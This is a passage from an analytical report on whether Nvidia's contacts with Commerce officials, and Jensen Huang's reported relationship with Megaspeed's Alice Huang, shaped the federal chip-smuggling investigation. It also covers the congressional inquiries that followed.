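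This does not settle the conflict question, because government officials can judge whether someone is a security risk but are unlikely to know whether he told his colleagues about the relationship before asking them to look into Megaspeed. The finding about his candour is more relevant. It came after a series of meetings with him, but the board has not published what he said in them or whether he had told any director about the relationship before the press reported it.

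The directors also reinstated him before their own investigation had finished. A committee made up only of independent directors is running the investigation with outside lawyers, and the board says it will be completed. Nvidia said the investigation concerns reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted Jensen Huang. If it is limited to those reports, the committee might never examine why Nvidia sold to Megaspeed or who wanted Teter to call Commerce.

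Some of the board's other changes would help with a future conflict. A new committee of independent directors will oversee export compliance, and a new chief compliance officer will report to a board committee, so that officer can block a sale without the chief executive's approval. The chief security officer, however, will now report directly to Jensen Huang, which gives security more weight inside the company but would be awkward if the concern were Huang's own contacts. Neither the board's announcement nor Huang's written testimony mentions him stepping aside from decisions about Megaspeed.

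### What Congress asked

On 4 November, before the board had acted, three House chairmen wrote to Jensen Huang about his dealings with Alice Huang and Nvidia's protections against espionage. John Moolenaar of the select committee on China, Brian Mast of Foreign Affairs and Rick Crawford of Intelligence asked him to reply by 11 November and attend a closed briefing on 18 November, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Seek Briefing from Jensen Huang* (2026). The chairmen's press release called Alice Huang "a publicly reported Chinese intelligence asset". That phrase relies on newspaper reports without confirming them, even though Crawford's committee oversees the intelligence agencies.

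They had to ask again on 12 November, and the closed interview took place on 1 December, lasting more than 11 hours. Mast told reporters afterwards that Jensen Huang had often answered "I don't know" or "I don't recall", and that in his opinion this showed "willful blindness" about national security, Paoletto reports. That phrase comes close to what the export rules call knowledge. Nvidia said that Teter's testimony the next day built on Jensen Huang's and reflected the company's commitment to working with the government on national security. The committees have since released transcripts of both interviews, according to CBS News' *House lawmakers release transcript of Nvidia general counsel Tim Teter interview* (2026).

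The Senate Banking Committee questioned Jensen Huang in public on 3 December. Its chairman, Tim Scott, said the committee would find out "who knew what and when they knew it" and that he would demand that Nvidia preserve all its records on the subject (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, wanted to know whether Huang had put profits ahead of national security and why the government had let him. She said the affair itself was not the main issue. She also accused him of lying to the public and to investors about sales to China. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls.

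Senators from both parties asked about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed. In his written testimony, he said, "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China." He said Nvidia had teams looking into the recent reports and would cooperate with any government inquiry. He also wrote that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to "any customer it believed was diverting or would divert" them to China.

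Those answers are about what he and Nvidia believed and do not settle whether Nvidia ignored warning signs. The relationship makes his belief weaker evidence about Megaspeed, because he had a personal reason to trust the person who ran it. He conceded at the hearing that smuggling takes place in general, and five days later prosecutors alleged that it had taken place on Megaspeed's behalf.

Republicans were among the harshest questioners. Mollman and Feldman report that Senator Katie Britt suggested his mistakes came from arrogance rather than naivety, and that Senator Pete Ricketts called for subpoenas to make Nvidia's directors testify. The directors could say under oath when they learned of the relationship and which officials assured them that Jensen Huang was not a risk. The committee has already authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

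### Whether the relationship led to the contact with Commerce

No public evidence shows that the relationship caused Nvidia to contact Commerce. But Teter's testimony connects Alice Huang to the contact, because he spoke to her after she met with Jensen Huang and the other executives, and shortly before he called Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS.

When Moolenaar and Mast released Teter's transcript on 7 December, they wrote in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript* (2026) that Nvidia had engaged with the US government "in response to Alice Huang's request for information" about Singapore's investigation. This is a stronger claim than the one in the summary Mast's own committee had published five days earlier, which said that Nvidia's executives wanted to find out. If the chairmen's later description is accurate, Nvidia was seeking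 answers that Alice Huang wanted for herself. However, the head of a large customer might get that kind of help without any personal tie. Jay Puri, who runs Nvidia's worldwide sales, and a lawyer for Megaspeed were both at the meeting, so it was at least partly about business.

If Teter did not know about the relationship, as he testified, he could not have knowingly acted for its sake. According to *THE TETER TRANSCRIPTS* (Shalev, 2026), he learned of it shortly before the Financial Times reported it in November 2026 and described it as "Not good". He maintained that he had acted for Nvidia. He said that one must consider the possibility of a favour to Alice Huang, so he cannot rule it out, but the House committee's summary of his evidence mentions no instruction or message pointing to one.

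There is reason to treat his evidence with some caution. He told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that he had "personal feelings" about Jensen Huang's reinstatement, partly because he believes that Jensen Huang withheld information from him. He also benefits if people believe he made the call without knowing about the conflict. But if he did not know, Nvidia lost its best chance to deal with the conflict, because a general counsel who knew could have told Jensen Huang to stay out of the matter or asked outside lawyers to decide whether Nvidia should approach the government.

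Later events partly support the view that Alice Huang did not get special treatment. Nvidia banned sales to Megaspeed in 2025. In May 2026, while Jensen Huang was in Beijing, she asked for a job in Nvidia's government affairs team in China and did not get it. According to the committee's summary, she approached a group of employees, but Representative Gregory Meeks said Teter had testified that Alice Huang asked Jensen Huang, Paoletto reports. The difference matters because a request to Jensen Huang would have made him face the conflict directly. Both events came after the call to Kessler, though, so they don't rule out earlier special treatment.

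Messages between Jensen Huang and Alice Huang from around the time of the 2025 meeting would be the most direct evidence of why Nvidia acted. Nvidia's treatment of other customers would also be useful evidence. The relationship would explain little if Teter had also called the head of BIS about customers with no personal tie to Jensen Huang, but the suspicion of a favour would be harder to dismiss if he had called only about Megaspeed.

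## Did Nvidia's contact change the course of the case?

Influence on an official decision is undue when it comes from something other than the facts, the law or open argument, such as rank, access, a favour or a personal tie. Companies may lawfully lobby officials and ask them questions. If Nvidia had shown Commerce that all of Megaspeed's chips were in Malaysia, and the agents had checked this and closed the case, Nvidia's influence would have been proper. If the agents had dropped the case because Nvidia's lawyer knew their boss, the influence would have been undue, even if nobody had asked them to.

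US law has no general crime called undue influence. The nearest offences are bribery and obstructing a proceeding before a federal agency. Obstruction requires proof that the person acted corruptly or used threats or force. Prosecutors have not accused anyone at Nvidia or Commerce of either offence.

People who say that Nvidia influenced the Megaspeed case may mean any of four things:

| Claim | What has to be true | What would count against it |
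|---|---|---|
| The contact came before the transfer | Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, got in touch before Justice took the lead | A record of Justice taking the lead before Teter's call |
| The contact caused the transfer | Without it, Justice would have left Commerce in charge, at least for longer | A plan to move the case that predates the contact |
| The contact weakened or delayed the case | Investigators did less, or did it later, because of the contact | A case file in which the work carried on at the same pace |
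| Someone meant the contact to interfere | A person at Nvidia or Commerce wanted investigators to do less | Messages in which those involved wanted only information |

The contact could have weakened the case without causing the transfer, for example if nervous agents asked Nvidia fewer questions. Someone could also have meant to interfere and failed.

### Did the contact come before the transfer?

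Teter has described the contact under oath. Edwards (2026), in *'This stinks to high heavens'*, summarises a Bloomberg report that Teter called Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, in summer 2025 and asked whether the bureau had played a role in Singapore's detention of Alice Huang. Singapore's police interviewed her on 24 June. If Teter was asking about that interview, he called between 24 June and the end of August. By then he had also emailed the agents.

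The date of the transfer is not public. The New York Times put it after the email, while the two departments' joint statement implies that Justice took over soon after the June inspection. Justice could have taken the lead before Teter's email, but it would have had to do so less than ten weeks after the inspection.

The agents' behaviour in August makes this less likely, though. According to the newspaper, they turned Teter down and forwarded his emails to Kessler. If prosecutors had already been running the case, the agents would more likely have sent a lawyer's enquiry to them. They may have done that too, but no one has reported it. The contact therefore probably came before Justice took the lead. If the newspaper's sources are right about when Commerce's own work stopped, the contact almost certainly came before that too.

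### Did the contact cause the transfer?

The argument that it did is that the Justice Department took the case from Commerce because of Teter's email. The agents were alarmed by the email, which used their superior's name, and when word of it reached Justice, officials there feared that a future defendant could exploit it. The New York Times's sources support the claims that the agents were alarmed and the officials were afraid, but it is much harder for them to know what Justice would have done if Teter had never written.

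The Justice Department might well have taken the case anyway, because only its prosecutors can bring criminal charges, the suspected trade was worth billions of dollars, and most of the people involved were abroad. By the end of June the agents had requested Nvidia's sales records, inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, so it was a natural point to involve prosecutors.

Other events came between Teter's email and the reported halt. In October 2025 the New York Times made the investigation public, and a Republican senator demanded action. Unnamed sources say President Trump learned that month of Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang.

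Suspicions of spying could have moved the case to the Justice Department without Nvidia's involvement. The FBI, which is part of the department, leads American counterintelligence work. If officials thought in October that Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang, was working for a Chinese spy agency, they had good reason to put Justice in charge. *Top Trump Goon Thrown Under the Bus by His Own Team* (Neal, 2026) reports that Huang and the Chinese government both deny that she is a spy. No public account gives the suspicions as the reason for the transfer, but they would explain it at least as well as an email that the agents had already rebuffed.

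Ordinary escalation explains why Justice took the lead better than it explains why the agents were told to stop. BIS agents worked alongside prosecutors on the Texas and Super Micro cases. If Justice told the Megaspeed agents to stop completely, it treated that case differently, and Teter's contact is one obvious difference. But two cases are a small basis for comparison, and Justice may have asked Commerce to pause only its civil inquiry, which would be routine. The contact may have affected how Justice took over the case more than whether it did.

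### Causing the transfer is different from weakening the case

Officials told the New York Times that the case was transferred to protect it. If they are right, Nvidia's contact with investigators could have caused the transfer without helping Megaspeed or Nvidia.

Suppose a supplier's lawyer sends agents an improper email, and their bureau responds by handing the case to the FBI. The email has caused a transfer, but the suspect is worse off because the new team obtains bank records that the old one never requested. Now suppose the bureau keeps the case, but the agents put off interviewing the supplier for six months because they would have to explain the interview to their boss. The suspect gains six months even though the case was never transferred.

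The Megaspeed case looks more like the first example. It went to a department that can seek prison sentences and that Kessler does not supervise, and prosecutors later alleged that a group of defendants had diverted servers on Megaspeed's behalf. Nvidia received subpoenas as a witness in active criminal cases in early December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Lutnick Agrees to Testify Before Senate Banking Committee* (2026). The transfer was a poor result for anyone at Nvidia who had hoped the case would be dropped.

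The transfer may still have set the investigation back. A new team needs time to learn a case, and the BIS agents had met Alice Huang and seen the site. If they had to stop work entirely, the investigation lost the people who knew it best. Whether the transfer helped or hurt the case overall depends on what the Justice Department did between taking over and the spring of 2026, which neither department has described.

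### What CBS News reported

On 3 December 2026, CBS News published an investigation into how Commerce handled suspected smuggling of Nvidia chips. Edwards writes that the report relied on four unnamed people familiar with BIS's enforcement arm. They alleged that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Kessler and others interfered with dozens of investigations in 2025, and that investigators became so frustrated that they began taking cases to the FBI.

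A former official said "cases died inside Commerce." Another source said "50 or 60 investigations" involving Nvidia chips and third-party companies were "macheted down" after repeated meetings with Nvidia executives, including Teter and Jensen Huang. A Commerce official said investigations into some high-volume chip exporters "just went away."

Accounts of the CBS investigation name two companies, Super Micro and Megaspeed. Neal writes that officials alleged the department's leaders had pushed back even on the Megaspeed investigation. A Commerce official gave Newsweek a different account, saying Kessler told the agents to carry on and follow the rules.

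Lutnick's spokesperson called any allegation of interference "completely false", and Lutnick says he has "nothing to hide". Nvidia did not respond to CBS. Two weeks earlier, a BIS spokesperson told Reuters that the bureau "enforces aggressively across the board", including against chip smuggling, according to AsiaOne.

Four people with knowledge of the enforcement arm are a reasonable basis for a report, especially if they did not all rely on the same information. But the figure of 50 or 60 comes from only one of them, and some of the sources have left the government and may have grievances. Some cases should also end early because the tip behind them was wrong, and the meetings with Nvidia may have come before the cuts without causing them. A list of the cases, with the date and reason each was closed, would be much stronger evidence than the number.

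The claim about Super Micro is the most useful because it is specific enough to check. Commerce investigators reportedly opened that case, which later produced the charges involving Megaspeed. A former law enforcement official said "it began as an export enforcement case", and added, "You don't normally bring a partner in unless you are really stopped up." The official is inferring that the investigators were blocked, and BIS and the FBI often work together by choice. But if the official is right, the case may have succeeded because investigators took it outside Commerce, and the charges of December 2026 are not evidence that enforcement inside Commerce was working well.

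CBS's reporting makes it more plausible that Nvidia's access to Commerce affected enforcement in general, but it also makes Teter's August email less important. If dozens of chip cases stalled in 2025, the Megaspeed case might have stalled even without the email.

One source told CBS that Teter and Kessler spoke several times a day. If so, the call about Alice Huang was one of many, and investigators would have to look at the whole relationship. Many of the calls were probably about licences, since the rules on Nvidia's sales to China were changing that year. The number of calls is evidence that Nvidia had access to Kessler, but investigators would need to know what was said to establish what Nvidia gained from it.

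### Did the case lose strength or time?

In June 2025 the agents were making progress. They then reportedly had to get Kessler's approval for contact with Nvidia and avoid naming Megaspeed to outsiders, and their work later stopped. Megaspeed imported 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in November 2025, and Commerce did not put it on the Entity List for another year. Nvidia's contact did real damage if the agents would otherwise have continued and cut off Megaspeed's chip supply.

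Nvidia's contact seems to have done little harm to the criminal evidence, because the agents told Teter nothing and had already taken their main known steps. Prosecutors brought charges involving Megaspeed at most about fourteen months after the halt.

Nvidia's contact may not explain the delay in blacklisting Megaspeed. Stephen Wilcox, a former BIS official, told Newsweek that Commerce should have listed the company when the investigation began, according to Mollman. The investigation began in 2024, before Lutnick took office and well before Teter's call, so Commerce had at least five months to propose a listing without any pressure from this contact. Lutnick's reported opposition to new restrictions on about 100 other companies could explain much of the later delay.

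Wilcox also said it would be unusual for Commerce to disregard other agencies' advice on such a listing. This supports the criticism of Commerce in 2026, when several departments reportedly wanted Megaspeed listed, but it doesn't connect the decision to Nvidia. Teter testified that he did not believe he had encouraged Commerce to list the company or discouraged it from doing so. He may not know what Kessler concluded from their conversations, but no one has publicly contradicted him.

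If the contact did harm, it was most likely between August and November 2025. In July, Megaspeed had ordered $804 million of GB300 systems from the server maker Aivres. If the agents had wanted to ask Nvidia about pending deliveries in September, they would have needed Kessler's clearance under the reported instruction. Had they asked promptly, Nvidia might have led them to the order, and BIS could have written to Aivres to require a licence before the systems left. If clearance had taken six weeks, or the agents had decided not to ask, the systems could have shipped in the meantime.

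There is no public evidence that Nvidia's contact changed the course of the case. A log of the agents' requests to Kessler and his replies would establish whether the instruction slowed the agents down, and would help establish whether he gave it himself.

### Budget, staff and management at BIS

BIS might also have handled the case slowly because the bureau is small. Congress gave it about $191 million for the 2025 fiscal year to write the rules, decide licence applications and enforce export controls around the world. Megaspeed's July order from Aivres was worth more than four times that amount. In 2025 the bureau had only one export control officer, who carries out end-use checks abroad, for all of Southeast Asia.

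This could explain why the agents took months to inspect Megaspeed, or why they did not count every chip, but it doesn't explain a sudden halt well. Agents with too little time usually leave a case open and return to it when they can. The budget was also small in 2024, when Commerce opened the investigation, so it can't by itself explain a change in late 2025.

Staff losses could be that change. If two of the four people who understood a set of shipping records resigned, the other two might need months to catch up. But no public account gives the size of the Megaspeed team or shows that anyone left it. Staff losses would also be an innocent reason for the Justice Department to take over, since the FBI has far more agents.

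Poor management might also explain the instruction to go through Kessler. In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*, former officials describe "chaos" and "micromanaging" under Lutnick. Managers who want to approve everything would want to approve contact with Nvidia too, so the instruction might have been typical of the department. But these officials also allege that the department failed to act on evidence of smuggling, so they do not offer the chaos as an excuse.

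Comparing Megaspeed with cases unrelated to Nvidia would help separate these explanations. If investigations into machine tools and aircraft parts also slowed in 2025, staff, money or management would be the likelier cause. A slowdown only in the Nvidia cases would make the company's access to officials much harder to dismiss as a cause.

### What seventeen defendants can show

In their joint statement, the departments responded to doubts about enforcement partly by citing seventeen defendants in six semiconductor smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. These figures are good evidence that chip smuggling cases could reach prosecutors, and they rule out the strongest criticism, that the government had stopped pursuing such cases altogether.

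A count of charges is much less useful for judging whether Commerce dropped cases that it should have kept, because it leaves out the cases that ended before anyone was charged. Suppose a bureau opens 60 investigations and prosecutors bring charges in six. The count would be the same whether agents found an innocent explanation for the other 54 or had strong evidence in 30 cases and managers stopped 24 of them.

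The six investigations may not be comparable with the 50 or 60 that CBS's source described, because the two figures may not cover the same cases or the same period. If they do, 10 to 12 percent of the investigations succeeded, but it is impossible to tell whether that is low without knowing what share of BIS investigations normally end in charges.

It is also unclear who deserves credit for the six cases. The Justice Department brings the charges. If Commerce's investigators took stalled cases to the FBI, as CBS reported, interference inside Commerce could have increased the number of prosecutions. The Super Micro case is almost certainly one of the six, since it was the government's best-known chip smuggling case. By CBS's account, it is also the main example of a case that investigators had to take elsewhere.

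Counting defendants adds little, because prosecutors can add them without a new investigation. When they added Shuwei Shao to the Super Micro case in December, the number of defendants presumably rose to eighteen, but the number of investigations stayed at six. A more informative record would list every chip investigation that Commerce opened after January 2025, when the department closed or transferred each one, who made that decision and why.

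### Did anyone mean to interfere?

Intent to interfere is harder to prove than an effect on the case. It requires evidence that someone wanted the investigators to do less, and did not only want to know what they were doing. That person need not have been Teter. An executive could have had a bad motive for sending Teter, even if Teter did not share it, or Kessler could have protected Nvidia without anyone at the company asking.

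Several facts make people suspicious of Nvidia's contact with investigators. Teter went to the head of the bureau, then used Kessler's name with the agents and asked to meet one of them. His first question was reportedly about what had happened to Alice Huang, which had little obvious connection to Nvidia's own export licences. Nvidia also stood to lose sales if the government restricted Megaspeed, a valuable customer.

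Jensen Huang may have had a personal motive if his relationship with Alice Huang had begun by the time Nvidia contacted Commerce. Repocharts' *Lutnick Reportedly Blocked Nvidia Chip Smuggling Probes at Commerce* (2026), a blog post based on other outlets' coverage, reports that he told senators the relationship began in the second half of 2024 and continued into early 2026. If this second-hand account is accurate, he had a conflict of interest when Nvidia made contact, but that would not show that he used Teter to act on it.

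The main objection is that Teter is not known to have asked anyone to slow or drop the investigation. Mollman reports that Teter testified he had contacted BIS to find out what was happening and whether Nvidia could provide information. This supports Nvidia's claim that it wanted to help as well as to ask questions. Teter also put his request to the agents in writing, which would have been a strange way to apply improper pressure in secret, though he might have done so if he thought Kessler's name made the request acceptable.

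Commerce has disputed Teter's use of Kessler's name. A department official told Newsweek that Kessler had not explicitly authorised Nvidia beforehand to contact the investigators. If Teter knew he had no permission, he misled the agents, and his intentions would look much worse. Commerce's explanation would be wrong if Kessler did give permission.

Congress may get some evidence of what Nvidia already knew when it called. Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, reports that a Republican senator has demanded Commerce's letters to the company. Jensen Huang maintains that Nvidia did not know about diversion. If Commerce had plainly warned Nvidia about Megaspeed in those letters before the summer of 2025, Teter's questions would look less like a supplier's attempt to find out whether anything was wrong. But a warning could also have given him a proper reason to call, so the letters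 would need to be read alongside his instructions from Nvidia's executives.

On 7 December, the chairmen of the House committees that had questioned Teter said there were "real questions" about whether Jensen Huang had directed Nvidia to take improper actions on behalf of Megaspeed and Alice Huang. They had Teter's full evidence by then but announced no finding.

### The inquiries into influence

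In their letter of 19 November to Lutnick, House Democrats Gregory Meeks and Sydney Kamlager-Dove asked whether Nvidia had received any non-public information about the evidence, the targets or possible enforcement action. They also asked whether officials had raised concerns about Kessler's role, and whether Lutnick himself had communicated with Nvidia about Megaspeed. On the case itself, they asked whether BIS had suspended its investigation, and when and why the case went to the Justice Department.

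Full answers would do much to establish the order of events and the reason for the transfer. A week after the 1 December deadline, Mollman was still listing the Democrats' questions as questions for Lutnick. As members of the minority, they cannot on their own force the department to reply until January 2027, when their party takes control of both chambers.

Lutnick had agreed to testify publicly before the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December, according to CBS News' *Lutnick agrees to testify as Bessent blames him*. Bragg (2026) reported in *GOP senator floats Lutnick subpoena after he backs out of testimony* that Lutnick then withdrew and a Republican senator raised the possibility of a subpoena. After negotiations involving the White House, Lutnick agreed on 2 December to testify on 17 December.

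Despite Lutnick's assurance, the committee voted the next day, with no audible opposition, to let its chairman subpoena him if he fails to appear (Lotz and Pantazi, 2026, *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing*). The hearing had not taken place by 8 December. Reluctance to testify in public is weak evidence of wrongdoing, since cabinet members often try to avoid hostile hearings.

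Lutnick can tell the committee whether he discussed Megaspeed with Nvidia and whether he knew about the instructions to the agents. He may know less about what Kessler said to Teter. Wilcox suggested that Congress subpoena Kessler and other senior officials. That would help because they were closer to the decisions. The Justice officials who took the case could best explain why they took it.

Some lawmakers are already discussing penalties. Senator Chris Van Hollen, who is in line to chair the subcommittee that oversees Commerce's funding, said he was prepared to withhold money from the department. Others have suggested taking export controls away from Lutnick or removing him from office. If a funding cut reached BIS, its agents would have even less to spend on finding chips, regardless of what their leaders had done.

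Attorney General Todd Blanche said on 6 December that the Justice Department was not investigating Lutnick, EconoTimes reported. Even if accurate, his statement does not mean that prosecutors had examined Lutnick's conduct and cleared him, and as reported it did not cover Kessler. Commerce's inspector general could look into both men's actions without waiting for prosecutors.
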